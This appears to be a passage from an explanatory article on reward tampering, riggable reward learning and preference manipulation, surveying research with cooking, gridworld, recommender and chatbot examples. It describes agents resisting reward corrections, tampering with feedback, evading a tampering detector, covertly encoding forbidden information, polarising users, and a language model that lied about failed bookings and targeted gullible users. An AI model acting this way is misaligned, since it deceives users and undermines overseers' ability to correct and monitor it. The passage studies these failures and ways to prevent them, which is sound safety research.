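- Rewards are *state-based*, meaning that they depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force at the time. A bonus program that paid the cook extra for every week without an edit would break this assumption, and the cook would gain by blocking edits.

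*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) builds the idea into standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The agent learns a model of the reward from early experience that contains no exploits. When a later experience brings a reward that the model didn't predict, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with that experience and one without. It then scores both copies by its current estimates of the total intended reward, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores worse. If those estimates are never wrong by more than ε, the agent rejects every experience that would reduce its total intended reward by more than 2ε.

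One of the seven tasks Opryshko and colleagues tested was a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. In all seven, the agent trained with their full method did about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on the true reward, while standard agents exploited the flaw. Freezing the early reward model and training on its predictions worked equally well in five tasks, including rocks and diamonds, but failed badly in a task where those predictions were inaccurate. Without the exploit-free experience, the full method did no better than standard training. The researchers warn that a poor early model can entrench bad preferences, which is the same problem as protecting a wrong reward function from the user.

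### Learning that the agent can rig

An agent that ignores future corrections will never seek them, but one that plans for what it will learn about its objective may try to influence that learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the first answer as final. Becoming a banker would earn the child a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", and becoming a doctor would earn 1 if the answer is "doctor".

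If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*. Formally, there must be some rule that assigns a probability to each reward function *R* in each possible environment μ, so that after any history *h* of actions and observations the agent's belief is

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

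The agent's actions can then change only what it knows about the environment.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then determine the answer by choosing whom to ask. This process is *riggable*, because the agent's actions change the reward function it can expect to end up with.

A process can also be unriggable but still open to influence. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child still influences the answer, because the choice of parent decides it whenever the two disagree.

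Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why that influence can matter. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent's objective is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the objectives, so that it will be playing for its opponent to win. Each colour is equally likely to be the one it wants to win whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

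A worse fault of riggable processes is that an agent may accept a lower reward under every objective it could learn in order to steer which one it learns. If the child loses one point for asking the mother, a child who already knows what both parents will say still asks her, because the 9 points left are more than the 1 available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that relabelling the reward functions is enough to produce this behaviour in any riggable process, and that it never occurs in an unriggable one. They also say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for developers, who usually want to be able to correct a system after switching it on.

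### Learning the intended reward directly

One uninfluenceable design puts the intended reward function itself into the objective. Everitt and colleagues call it *direct learning*. The agent maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θᴿ*), where Θᴿ* is the hidden setting that the user intends, and treats whatever users say and do as evidence about it:

$$P(\Theta^R_*\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;P(\Theta^R_*)\,P(\text{data}\mid\Theta^R_*).$$

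The data affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions. Under counterparts of the three assumptions above, the agent's only reason to influence the data is therefore to make them more informative about what the user intends. The preference-directed cook reasons the same way. In the grid, an agent that knows it can trust the user's corrections visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If someone added an untrustworthy source of corrections, the agent would not learn from it.

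Learning from human feedback isn't enough to remove the incentive to tamper. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) compares reward modelling with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a form of direct learning in which a person and an AI system work towards a reward that only the person knows. In the diagram for reward modelling, a path leads from people's feedback through the reward model to the agent's reward. In the cooperative version, the reward comes from the true reward function. The agent never sees this reward, so it may be unsure how well it did even at the end.

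The design is also easy to implement incorrectly. A programmer might have the agent make a best guess of the intended function from the data so far and judge all its plans by that guess. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent ignores later changes to its objective. It would have no reason to visit the user, because its plans don't account for anything it might learn there. A true direct learner has to work out what it would know in each possible future.

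A deeper problem is that the designer has to supply the link between the preference and the data, *P*(data | Θᴿ*). In the kitchen example, this link is the assumption that the questionnaire is right 90% of the time. The agent can't learn the link from data within the model because it never observes the preference or the intended reward.

More readings of the form wouldn't help the cook, as two versions of the kitchen show. In the first, the diner wants beans on 30% of nights and the form is right 90% of the time, so it reads "beans" on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of nights. In the second, the diner wants beans on 70% of nights and the form is right only 10% of the time, so it reads "beans" on 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34% of nights. The cook can't tell these kitchens apart from a log of readings, however long. If it is in the second kitchen but assumes it is in the first, it will follow the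 form and serve the wrong dish on 90% of nights, even though it is trying to please the diner.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested deriving the link from an assumption that people act roughly rationally, meaning that they are more likely to choose actions that better serve their goals. Everitt and colleagues note that this assumption doesn't cover data the agent has tampered with. A direct learner with the wrong link may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even with the right link, it could interrogate the user by force to get more evidence.

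Later work has made direct learning more practical, but it still depends on a model of the user. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft without telling it what they wanted to build. People judged it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as a human expert. Those ratings don't measure resistance to tampering, and the method requires a model that predicts how people respond to the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that inferring what a person wants depends on their whole policy, not just on the action the assistant sees. If someone would have pointed at the fish whatever they wanted, pointing at it reveals nothing about what they want.

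Such an assistant also faces computational limits. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated interactions in which only the person sees the relevant facts and the assistant sees only what the person does. The paper gives algorithms guaranteeing that, over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best joint policies would earn. It also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

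### Asking what an uninfluenced user would have said

Another way to put the reward function beyond the agent's reach is to make it depend on something that didn't happen. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. If the agent has to maximise the reward function written in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence which function that is. If it has to maximise whatever function the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own. If it has to maximise the function that someone would have put there had the agent never been switched on, it can still write its own, but this doesn't change the function it has to maximise.

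In Everitt and colleagues' version, the designer chooses a fixed *safe policy* that should influence the user as little as possible. The agent maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ̃ᴿₜ), where *S*ₜ is the real state and Θ̃ᴿₜ is the setting the reward function would have had under the safe policy. The diagram contains two copies of the world. The agent's actions affect the states in one, and the reward function comes from the other, so no path leads from an action to the reward function used to score it. The agent may still have an incentive to influence the real reward function, but only to learn more about the hypothetical one.

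In the grid, the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that those corrections would have made the function favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this design in a small grid with the two parents, some money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each step cost 0.1. Their safe policy was to walk to the mother, so they took her answer as the correct one. The ordinary agent learned from whichever parent it asked first, and gave each career a probability of one half until it had asked. The table gives the average reward each agent's best policy would earn:

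| What the parents will say | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Agent using the safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the mother was certain to say "banker", the ordinary agent still walked over to ask her, because her answer counted only if the agent heard it. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and went for the money. In the last case, it asked the father because he was closer. The agent using the safe policy made none of these mistakes. But the experiment defined the mother's answer as correct, so it couldn't show whether consulting the mother was a good choice of safe policy.

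This design avoids direct learning's main difficulty, which is supplying the right link between preferences and data. If the user's corrections come from stable causes that would work the same way under the safe policy, the agent can learn from data how to predict them. But its target is still a measurement, even if the agent hasn't influenced it. A cook following this design would serve the dish indicated by the answers an untouched questionnaire would have collected, even on nights when those answers would have been wrong. Direct learning comes closer to acting on the preference, if someone can supply that link.

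The agent may also disregard a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy, such as one prompted by the agent's unexpected behavior. As a partial remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest building the agent to ignore the possibility that its learning process will change later. The agent then has no reason to resist if the user replaces that process with one that returns the current reward function. Neither design specifies what should happen when the agent changes the user's preferences. Path-specific objectives address that problem.

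### Protecting the inputs

None of this stops an agent from taping a picture of a diamond over its camera.

One solution is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, which records exactly what the agent has done. In the version of the grid with fake diamonds, such a function could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, pushes the diamond one step to the right and stops. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. But writing a function like the one for the grid requires already knowing how to do the task, in which case programming the agent to do it would be simpler. A history-based reward also can't deter an agent from replacing the reward function, because the old function no longer determines the reward after the replacement.

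A more practical proposal, from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens knows there is no diamond behind the picture. Observations still affect the reward through the agent's beliefs, but an agent with an accurate predictive model discounts observations it has faked. In the grid, the agent sees the real diamond before any tampering and can later clear its view, so tracking the diamond's location should help its model predict what it will see. A suitable reward function would then reward the agent for moving the real diamond.

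The agent could try to tamper with the predictive model instead. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first model would treat the second model's 90% confidence as 10%. An agent that anticipates such changes in representation may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, whereas one that ignores them has no incentive to influence it, as long as the model is private and the reward function stays fixed. In both cases, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, and the observations have to at least sometimes reveal whether the agent is making progress.

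In Opryshko and colleagues' experiments with the tomato-watering task, their method kept the agent from exploiting the bucket only when they gave it a predictive model that tracked which tomatoes were actually watered. In the real world, somebody would have to build that model or train it on observations that the agent hadn't yet corrupted.

### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

The designs so far mostly describe ideal planners. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes how ordinary training collects feedback. A supervisor gives an action a score, called *approval*, for how good it is, including its long-term consequences, and the agent learns to choose the action with the highest immediate score. Training this way removes the incentive to set up tampering for later, but the agent can still gain from an action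 that corrupts its own score.

To prevent this, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

Suppose cooking deserves a score of 1 and forging a slip deserves 0, but forging adds 10 to any score given that evening. An agent that does each half the time and asks about the action it has just taken receives 1 for cooking and 10 for forging, so it learns to forge. If it instead chooses which action to ask about independently of what it did, forging raises half of the scores for each action. The average score is then 1 + 5 = 6 for cooking and 0 + 5 = 5 for forging, so cooking keeps its one-point lead.

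Uesato and colleagues prove this in general for corruption that adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about. Write δ for the true approval, *k* for the action in question and *c* for the corruption. Training by policy gradients then changes the policy, on average, by an amount proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

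The corruption separates into its own term because it depends on the action the agent carried out, which is independent of *k*. Raising the probability of some actions must lower the probability of others, so the last factor is always zero and the corruption drops out.

The assumption is strong, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. If forging adds 10 only to questions about forging, then forging averages 5, compared with 1 for cooking, and the agent learns to forge. A cook would have this effect if it persuaded the supervisor that forging is good.

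They tested the method in a 3D world where the agent collects apples and the feedback appears as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push around:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
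| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on the true reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. Using approval produced most of the reduction in tampering, and decoupling removed much of the tampering that remained. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

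The supervisor in these experiments was a network trained on the true rewards, so it gave better feedback than a person would. According to *REALab* (2020), which describes the test environment, tampering is also less likely there than in real life because the blocks are less closely connected to the task than human feedback is.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies short-sighted training with approval to language models. Its method trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The paper proves that this removes the agent's control incentive on later states and rewards. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, and its code did badly on a separate set of tests. The model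 trained with MONA earned a lower observed reward but wrote better code. In a gridworld, an agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block a camera with one box to collect the reward for two, while the short-sighted agent didn't.

The overseer has to judge a step by whether it looks useful, not by what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a model that summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality. The loan decision was then based only on the summary. In their data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. When they based approval on the score of a decision made by a fixed copy of the model, the first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. They confirmed this by changing only the nationality in the application.

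When an overseer judges steps in advance, the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. The agent also still has an incentive to make bad steps look good.

### Objectives are not yet agents

An agent with no incentive to tamper can still do the wrong thing. For example, the agent that protects its reward function gathers rocks without touching a parameter tile. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. Opryshko and colleagues describe a boat race in which the reward model has learned to reward collecting boosts. Their method would not stop a boat from circling forever to collect them, because the current reward model rewards this behavior.

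A good objective also doesn't guarantee that a trained system will pursue it. Everitt and colleagues analyse only *outer alignment*, whether the training objective is the right one, and not what the trained model itself aims at. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive that training provides, but that a model could still game its rewards for reasons it acquired elsewhere. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* calls an agent's utility "a kind of fiction" when all learning happens before deployment, because the finished policy then receives no reward. Treating the policy as a maximiser is useful only to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour.

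Even small details of the algorithm can change how often an agent tampers. Uesato and colleagues trained their decoupled Q-learning agent with and without a correction for how often it asked about each action. The feedback function was the same, but the agent tampered in 12% of episodes with the correction and 19% without it.

The habitual cook shows how an agent can fail to learn the objective it is trained on. Suppose a developer trains a cook to satisfy the diner's real wishes, in a kitchen where the form always works as usual. Making whatever dish the form names is the best policy on every night of training, so the cook may learn only that habit.

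## What if the agent can change the preference itself?

So far, the cook has had no effect on what the diner wants. But what people eat can change what they want to eat next. Suppose that a diner who gets only fish for thirty nights wants fish every night from then on. Until then, the diner still wants fish on 70% of nights.

During those thirty nights, a preference-directed cook that serves only fish pleases the diner with probability 0.7, instead of the 0.9 it would achieve by following the form, so it loses about six good dinners. Afterwards it pleases the diner every night, which is one more good dinner in every ten, so it makes up the loss after sixty more nights. A cook that wants good ratings faces the same trade-off. Its chance of a good rating falls from 0.82 to 0.66 for thirty nights and then rises to 0.90, so it also makes up its loss after sixty more nights.

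The earlier tests would not catch either cook once the diner's taste has changed. If the experimenter jams the form so that it always reads "beans" and tells the cook, the preference-directed cook serves fish and the diner is delighted. Separating the reading from the preference reveals nothing, because the cook has already changed the preference. The experimenter would have to compare the dinners with what the diner would have wanted if the cook had not served so much fish.

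This also shows that the idea of a preference-directed agent is incomplete. An agent can aim to give people what they want and still find that the easiest way is to change what they want. To rule this out, someone has to say which of a person's possible preferences the agent should satisfy.

### Training the agent again without the influence

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) proposes a counterfactual test for programs that recommend news and social media posts. User tampering is the paper's term for a recommender manipulating users' opinions because doing so increases engagement later.

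Their causal diagram includes the user's interests, which the recommender can't observe. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photos. The recommender has the same record for both, but only the first student is likely to click on an article about national politics. A recommendation can also change the user's interests and, through them, later clicks, as in Everitt and colleagues' recommender diagram. User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can increase its expected reward this way.

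To find out whether a trained recommender does so, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare its policy π with a hypothetical policy π′. The same training process would have produced π′ in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if, for some state *s*,

$$\pi(s)\neq\pi'(s).$$

In the kitchen, this means training a second cook in a setting where dinners don't affect anyone's tastes. Serving only fish for a month would lose that cook six good dinners it could never make up, so it would follow the form from the start, and comparing it with the first cook would reveal the tampering.

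This test compares two training processes, so it doesn't require knowing the finished agent's goals. It would catch a habitual cook that learned to start with a month of fish because this increased its reward in training. But it also catches harmless influence, such as a recommender that shows someone a beginner's article so that they will enjoy a harder one next week, because the recommender would behave differently if articles had no effect on people. The test is also hard to run outside a simulation, since nobody can make real users immune to what they read.

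Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earns 1 point per click. The most left-wing of the five simulated users starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article this user sees tends to make them more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this effect on evidence that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarised.

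The recommender learned to exploit its ability to change users' preferences. It spent roughly the first quarter of each session inferring the user's politics and the second quarter mostly showing articles from the opposite side. For the rest of the session, it mainly showed articles the user now agreed with more strongly than before. It did this to both left-wing and right-wing users, including some it had not encountered in training. Centrists, whose preferences it couldn't change, mostly got articles they already liked.

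A rough calculation shows why this pays. Thirty left-wing articles would earn an average of 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user. If it takes *k* right-wing articles to reach the 75% limit, the session instead earns at least

$$0.1k+0.75(30-k),$$

which is more than 12 for any *k* up to 16. The recommender can therefore spend over half the session on articles the user dislikes and still come out ahead.

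Kasirzadeh and Evans didn't train π′. They compared the recommender with one that chose articles at random and with a baseline that did so for ten articles, then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks. The baseline earned a similar total, which they take as a sign that training can favour tampering even when a safer policy does nearly as well. But the baseline's random phase would also have polarised some users by accident. The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a learning algorithm can find and use such an effect, but not how often this happens on real platforms.

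Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from tampering with a reward function. A recommender's reward function still counts clicks correctly after a user's opinions have changed. They call user tampering "transition tampering" because it changes how the user responds to articles, which is part of the recommender's environment. There is also no fixed intended setting to protect, because the user's interests can change in response to the recommendations.

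The distinction matters because several remedies for reward tampering assume that the reward function's hidden settings carry no information about how the world will behave. This assumption fails when those settings are a user's interests, which determine what the user will click on. Scoring recommendations with a model of the user's original interests avoids the assumption, but the model can go out of date. Someone who takes up politics of their own accord would still see few political articles.

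### Which preference should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what an AI system should aim for when preferences change. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, into a *dynamic-reward* version. The world has a state *s* and the person has a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* can change both, with probabilities

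$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times, and the model does not specify which score the system should maximise.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. This turns him into a believer by the next step, while showing him nothing turns him back. Each version of Bob scores the system's actions as follows:

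| | Shows nothing | Shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob the sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the believer | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts as a sceptic. Over three steps, the scores he gives at each step add up to 30 if the system shows him nothing, and to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if it shows him conspiracy theories throughout. A system that maximises this sum therefore turns Bob into a believer, although he objects at the start.

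Carroll and colleagues argue that we can conclude from these numbers that Bob is better off as a believer only if the scores of different versions of Bob are on the same scale and can be added up. The sceptic could also block the change by giving it a much lower score, but the believer could then raise his own score, and this could go on without end.

They compare eight notions of alignment, each with a different answer to whose scores count. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An AI assistant can encourage him to write or leave him alone.

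| Notion | Whose scores count | Does it show Bob conspiracy theories? | Does it push Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Yes | No |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have given without the system | No | Yes |
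| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how θ develops | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking only one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version that someone has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | No | No |

*ParetoUD*, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, allows a policy only if it is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

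$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{no action}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which any alternative that is better for one version is worse for another. In Bob's case, the sceptic rates any exposure to conspiracy theories below doing nothing, so doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

Each notion either permits influence that Carroll and colleagues consider undesirable or is often too cautious to be practical. ParetoUD and the constrained version avoid mistakes with Bob and Derek by doing nothing. The initial-reward notion protects Bob only if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, it keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind.

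Existing training methods resemble some of these notions. Training a recommender by reinforcement learning is close to real-time reward, because it counts clicks as they come in. Training a language model on human feedback is often closer to final reward, because people judge a response after it has affected them.

Limiting how far ahead a system looks doesn't reliably help either. It works for Bob, because over two steps, showing nothing earns 20 and showing conspiracy theories earns 0. But a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait makes users lose trust.

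Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would energise her. When she is tired, she rates being nudged −100. Once energised, she rates it 100, even for occasions when she is tired. Bob's ratings are the same, so any rule that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike. A rule that keeps Bob from the conspiracy theories also keeps the trainer from nudging Diana.

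Someone could add information to the model to tell the two cases apart, but that person would then be deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues already assume that the system knows every version's scores exactly, so better measurement would not solve the problem. Their small examples prove that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people.

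### Leaving the preference out of the objective

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt avoid having to say which preferences are good. They divide the world into ordinary parts, which the agent may use to reach its goal, and *delicate* parts, which it should not. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Users' political beliefs are an example.

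A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part *Z*. To score an action *a*, the designer works out the utility *U* it would bring if *Z* developed as it would have under some default action *ā*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,\big].$$

This is another nested counterfactual. The safe-policy reward function has the same structure, with the reward function as the delicate part.

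Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The reward is 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is blocking the short way. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person will keep blocking the short way whatever the agent does. Pushing the person doesn't raise a plan's score, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

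A cook with this objective would gain nothing from serving a month of fish, because its score would depend on the tastes the diner would have had anyway. But it also wouldn't try to avoid changing the diner's tastes by accident, because a path-specific agent has no reason to cause or prevent changes in preferences. Ward and colleagues contrast this with penalising an agent for its impact on preferences, which gives it a reason to stop people developing new interests.

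The difficulty is choosing the default. Farquhar and colleagues describe three options:

- **A default policy.** The designer simulates how the person's preferences would develop under some trusted policy. They consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good model of how people change.
- **A rule for the preferences themselves.** The designer assumes, for example, that people come to like their favourite topic slightly more each week.
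- **A fixed value.** The designer assumes that the preferences stay as they were when last recorded, which works only if they would have changed little.

If the designer keeps updating the fixed value, changes the agent makes by accident become part of the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues tested an agent that took a random action 10% of the time. When a random action pushed the person into the river, the agent deliberately took the short way afterwards. Similarly, a cook that had accidentally changed the diner's tastes would then serve the new favourite.

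Any set of options influences people's tastes at least slightly, so a default policy does too. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation of a recommender, users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, and all three kinds of default worked about equally well. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove this.

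When the agent acts over several steps, experiments alone can't determine how much of an action's effect passes through people's preferences, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

### Estimating and penalising shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate, before anyone uses a recommender, how it would change people's preferences. They trained a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what the users chose. The network estimates each user's next preferences, and a separate formula predicts the choices those preferences would lead to. The network can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a new recommender.

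The researchers decide which preference changes to flag by comparing them with "safe shifts". A safe shift could be no change at all, or it could be how preferences would develop if users saw random recommendations, which the researchers call *natural preference shifts*. They then ask how much users would have valued the items they chose if their preferences had followed the safe shift.

In the kitchen, this would mean judging each dinner by the tastes the diner would have had without the month of fish. A cook that has changed the diner's tastes scores 1.00 by the diner's actual wishes but only 0.70 by the original ones. A cook that follows the form and leaves the tastes alone scores 0.90 on both. With equal weights, changing the tastes gives a total of 1.70 and leaving them alone gives 1.80, so the cook no longer gains by changing them. It would still gain if the score by the original wishes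 had less than half the weight of the other.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. The table gives the total value of the items users chose over ten steps, according to three sets of preferences:

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

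The ordinary far-sighted recommender has the best score of the three in the first column, but the other two columns show that it achieved this by moving people towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Training on all three scores largely prevented this and reduced engagement by about 30%. The recommender trained this way was bound to do well on those scores, but the researchers also report that the preference changes it caused looked closer to the safe ones.

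These figures come from recommenders trained with direct access to the simulated users. When the researchers trained recommenders inside the learned model instead, the model overrated the one that ignored safe shifts, estimating the total of its three scores at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked that recommender well below the one trained on all three scores, whose true total was 15.52.

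With real users, nobody could check the estimates against true preferences, and the method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a far-sighted recommender would gain by shifting preferences.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a real platform, in which a temporary campaign for a social good made the platform more engaging. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign and changed what it showed them afterwards. The evidence suggests that this adaptation, rather than persuasion alone, explains the result. A lasting change in someone's clicks may therefore reflect a change in their feed rather than their tastes.

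### Learning to manipulate from user feedback

Chatbots can influence people more directly than a list of articles can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to get positive feedback from users simulated by other language models. Before this training, the model had already been through safety training and behaved acceptably in nearly all test conversations. After a few rounds of the new training, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

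In most of these cases, the user's preference doesn't change. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a booking that doesn't exist still wants the booking, so the measurement is wrong and the earlier tests apply. The case closest to preference change involves simulated users who are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Their good opinion of the chatbot afterwards was sincere. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

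The researchers also tested what happens when few users reward bad advice. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, the researchers gave it two conversations that differed only in how the user's character was described, and it behaved harmfully only with the gullible user. So the model's advice depends on who is likely to reward it, but the model may not represent the reward, since it could have learned to respond to signs of gullibility.

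Such narrow targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing in safety data improved the models' test scores but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour by much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead of lying to them.

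None of the users were real, but companies have since had milder versions of the problem, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers found thumbs-up clicks and similar signals unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, which taught the reward model to prefer long answers. They also tended to click it at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The developers now use these signals only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses. This reduces the pressure to game the feedback, though the feedback still influences which responses they choose.

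Personalisation could increase the risk. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours systems that learn what each user wants, but warns that these systems could gradually move people towards commercially or politically valuable preferences while appearing to serve them. It calls this "preference laundering".

### When influence is welcome

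People often want others to influence their preferences. A student expects a course to change what they find interesting, and someone in therapy may hope to stop wanting things that harm them. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing users' preferences for the better may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that preferences form largely through interaction, so AI systems can't avoid shaping them. Even asking about a preference can change it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. The diner's questionnaire might therefore affect what the diner wants, and the experimenter may have no unaffected preference to use as a baseline. Kanwal and Tran want developers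 to keep this influence within bounds and check that people endorse the changes on reflection. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to populations, whose norms change while AI systems are adapting to them.

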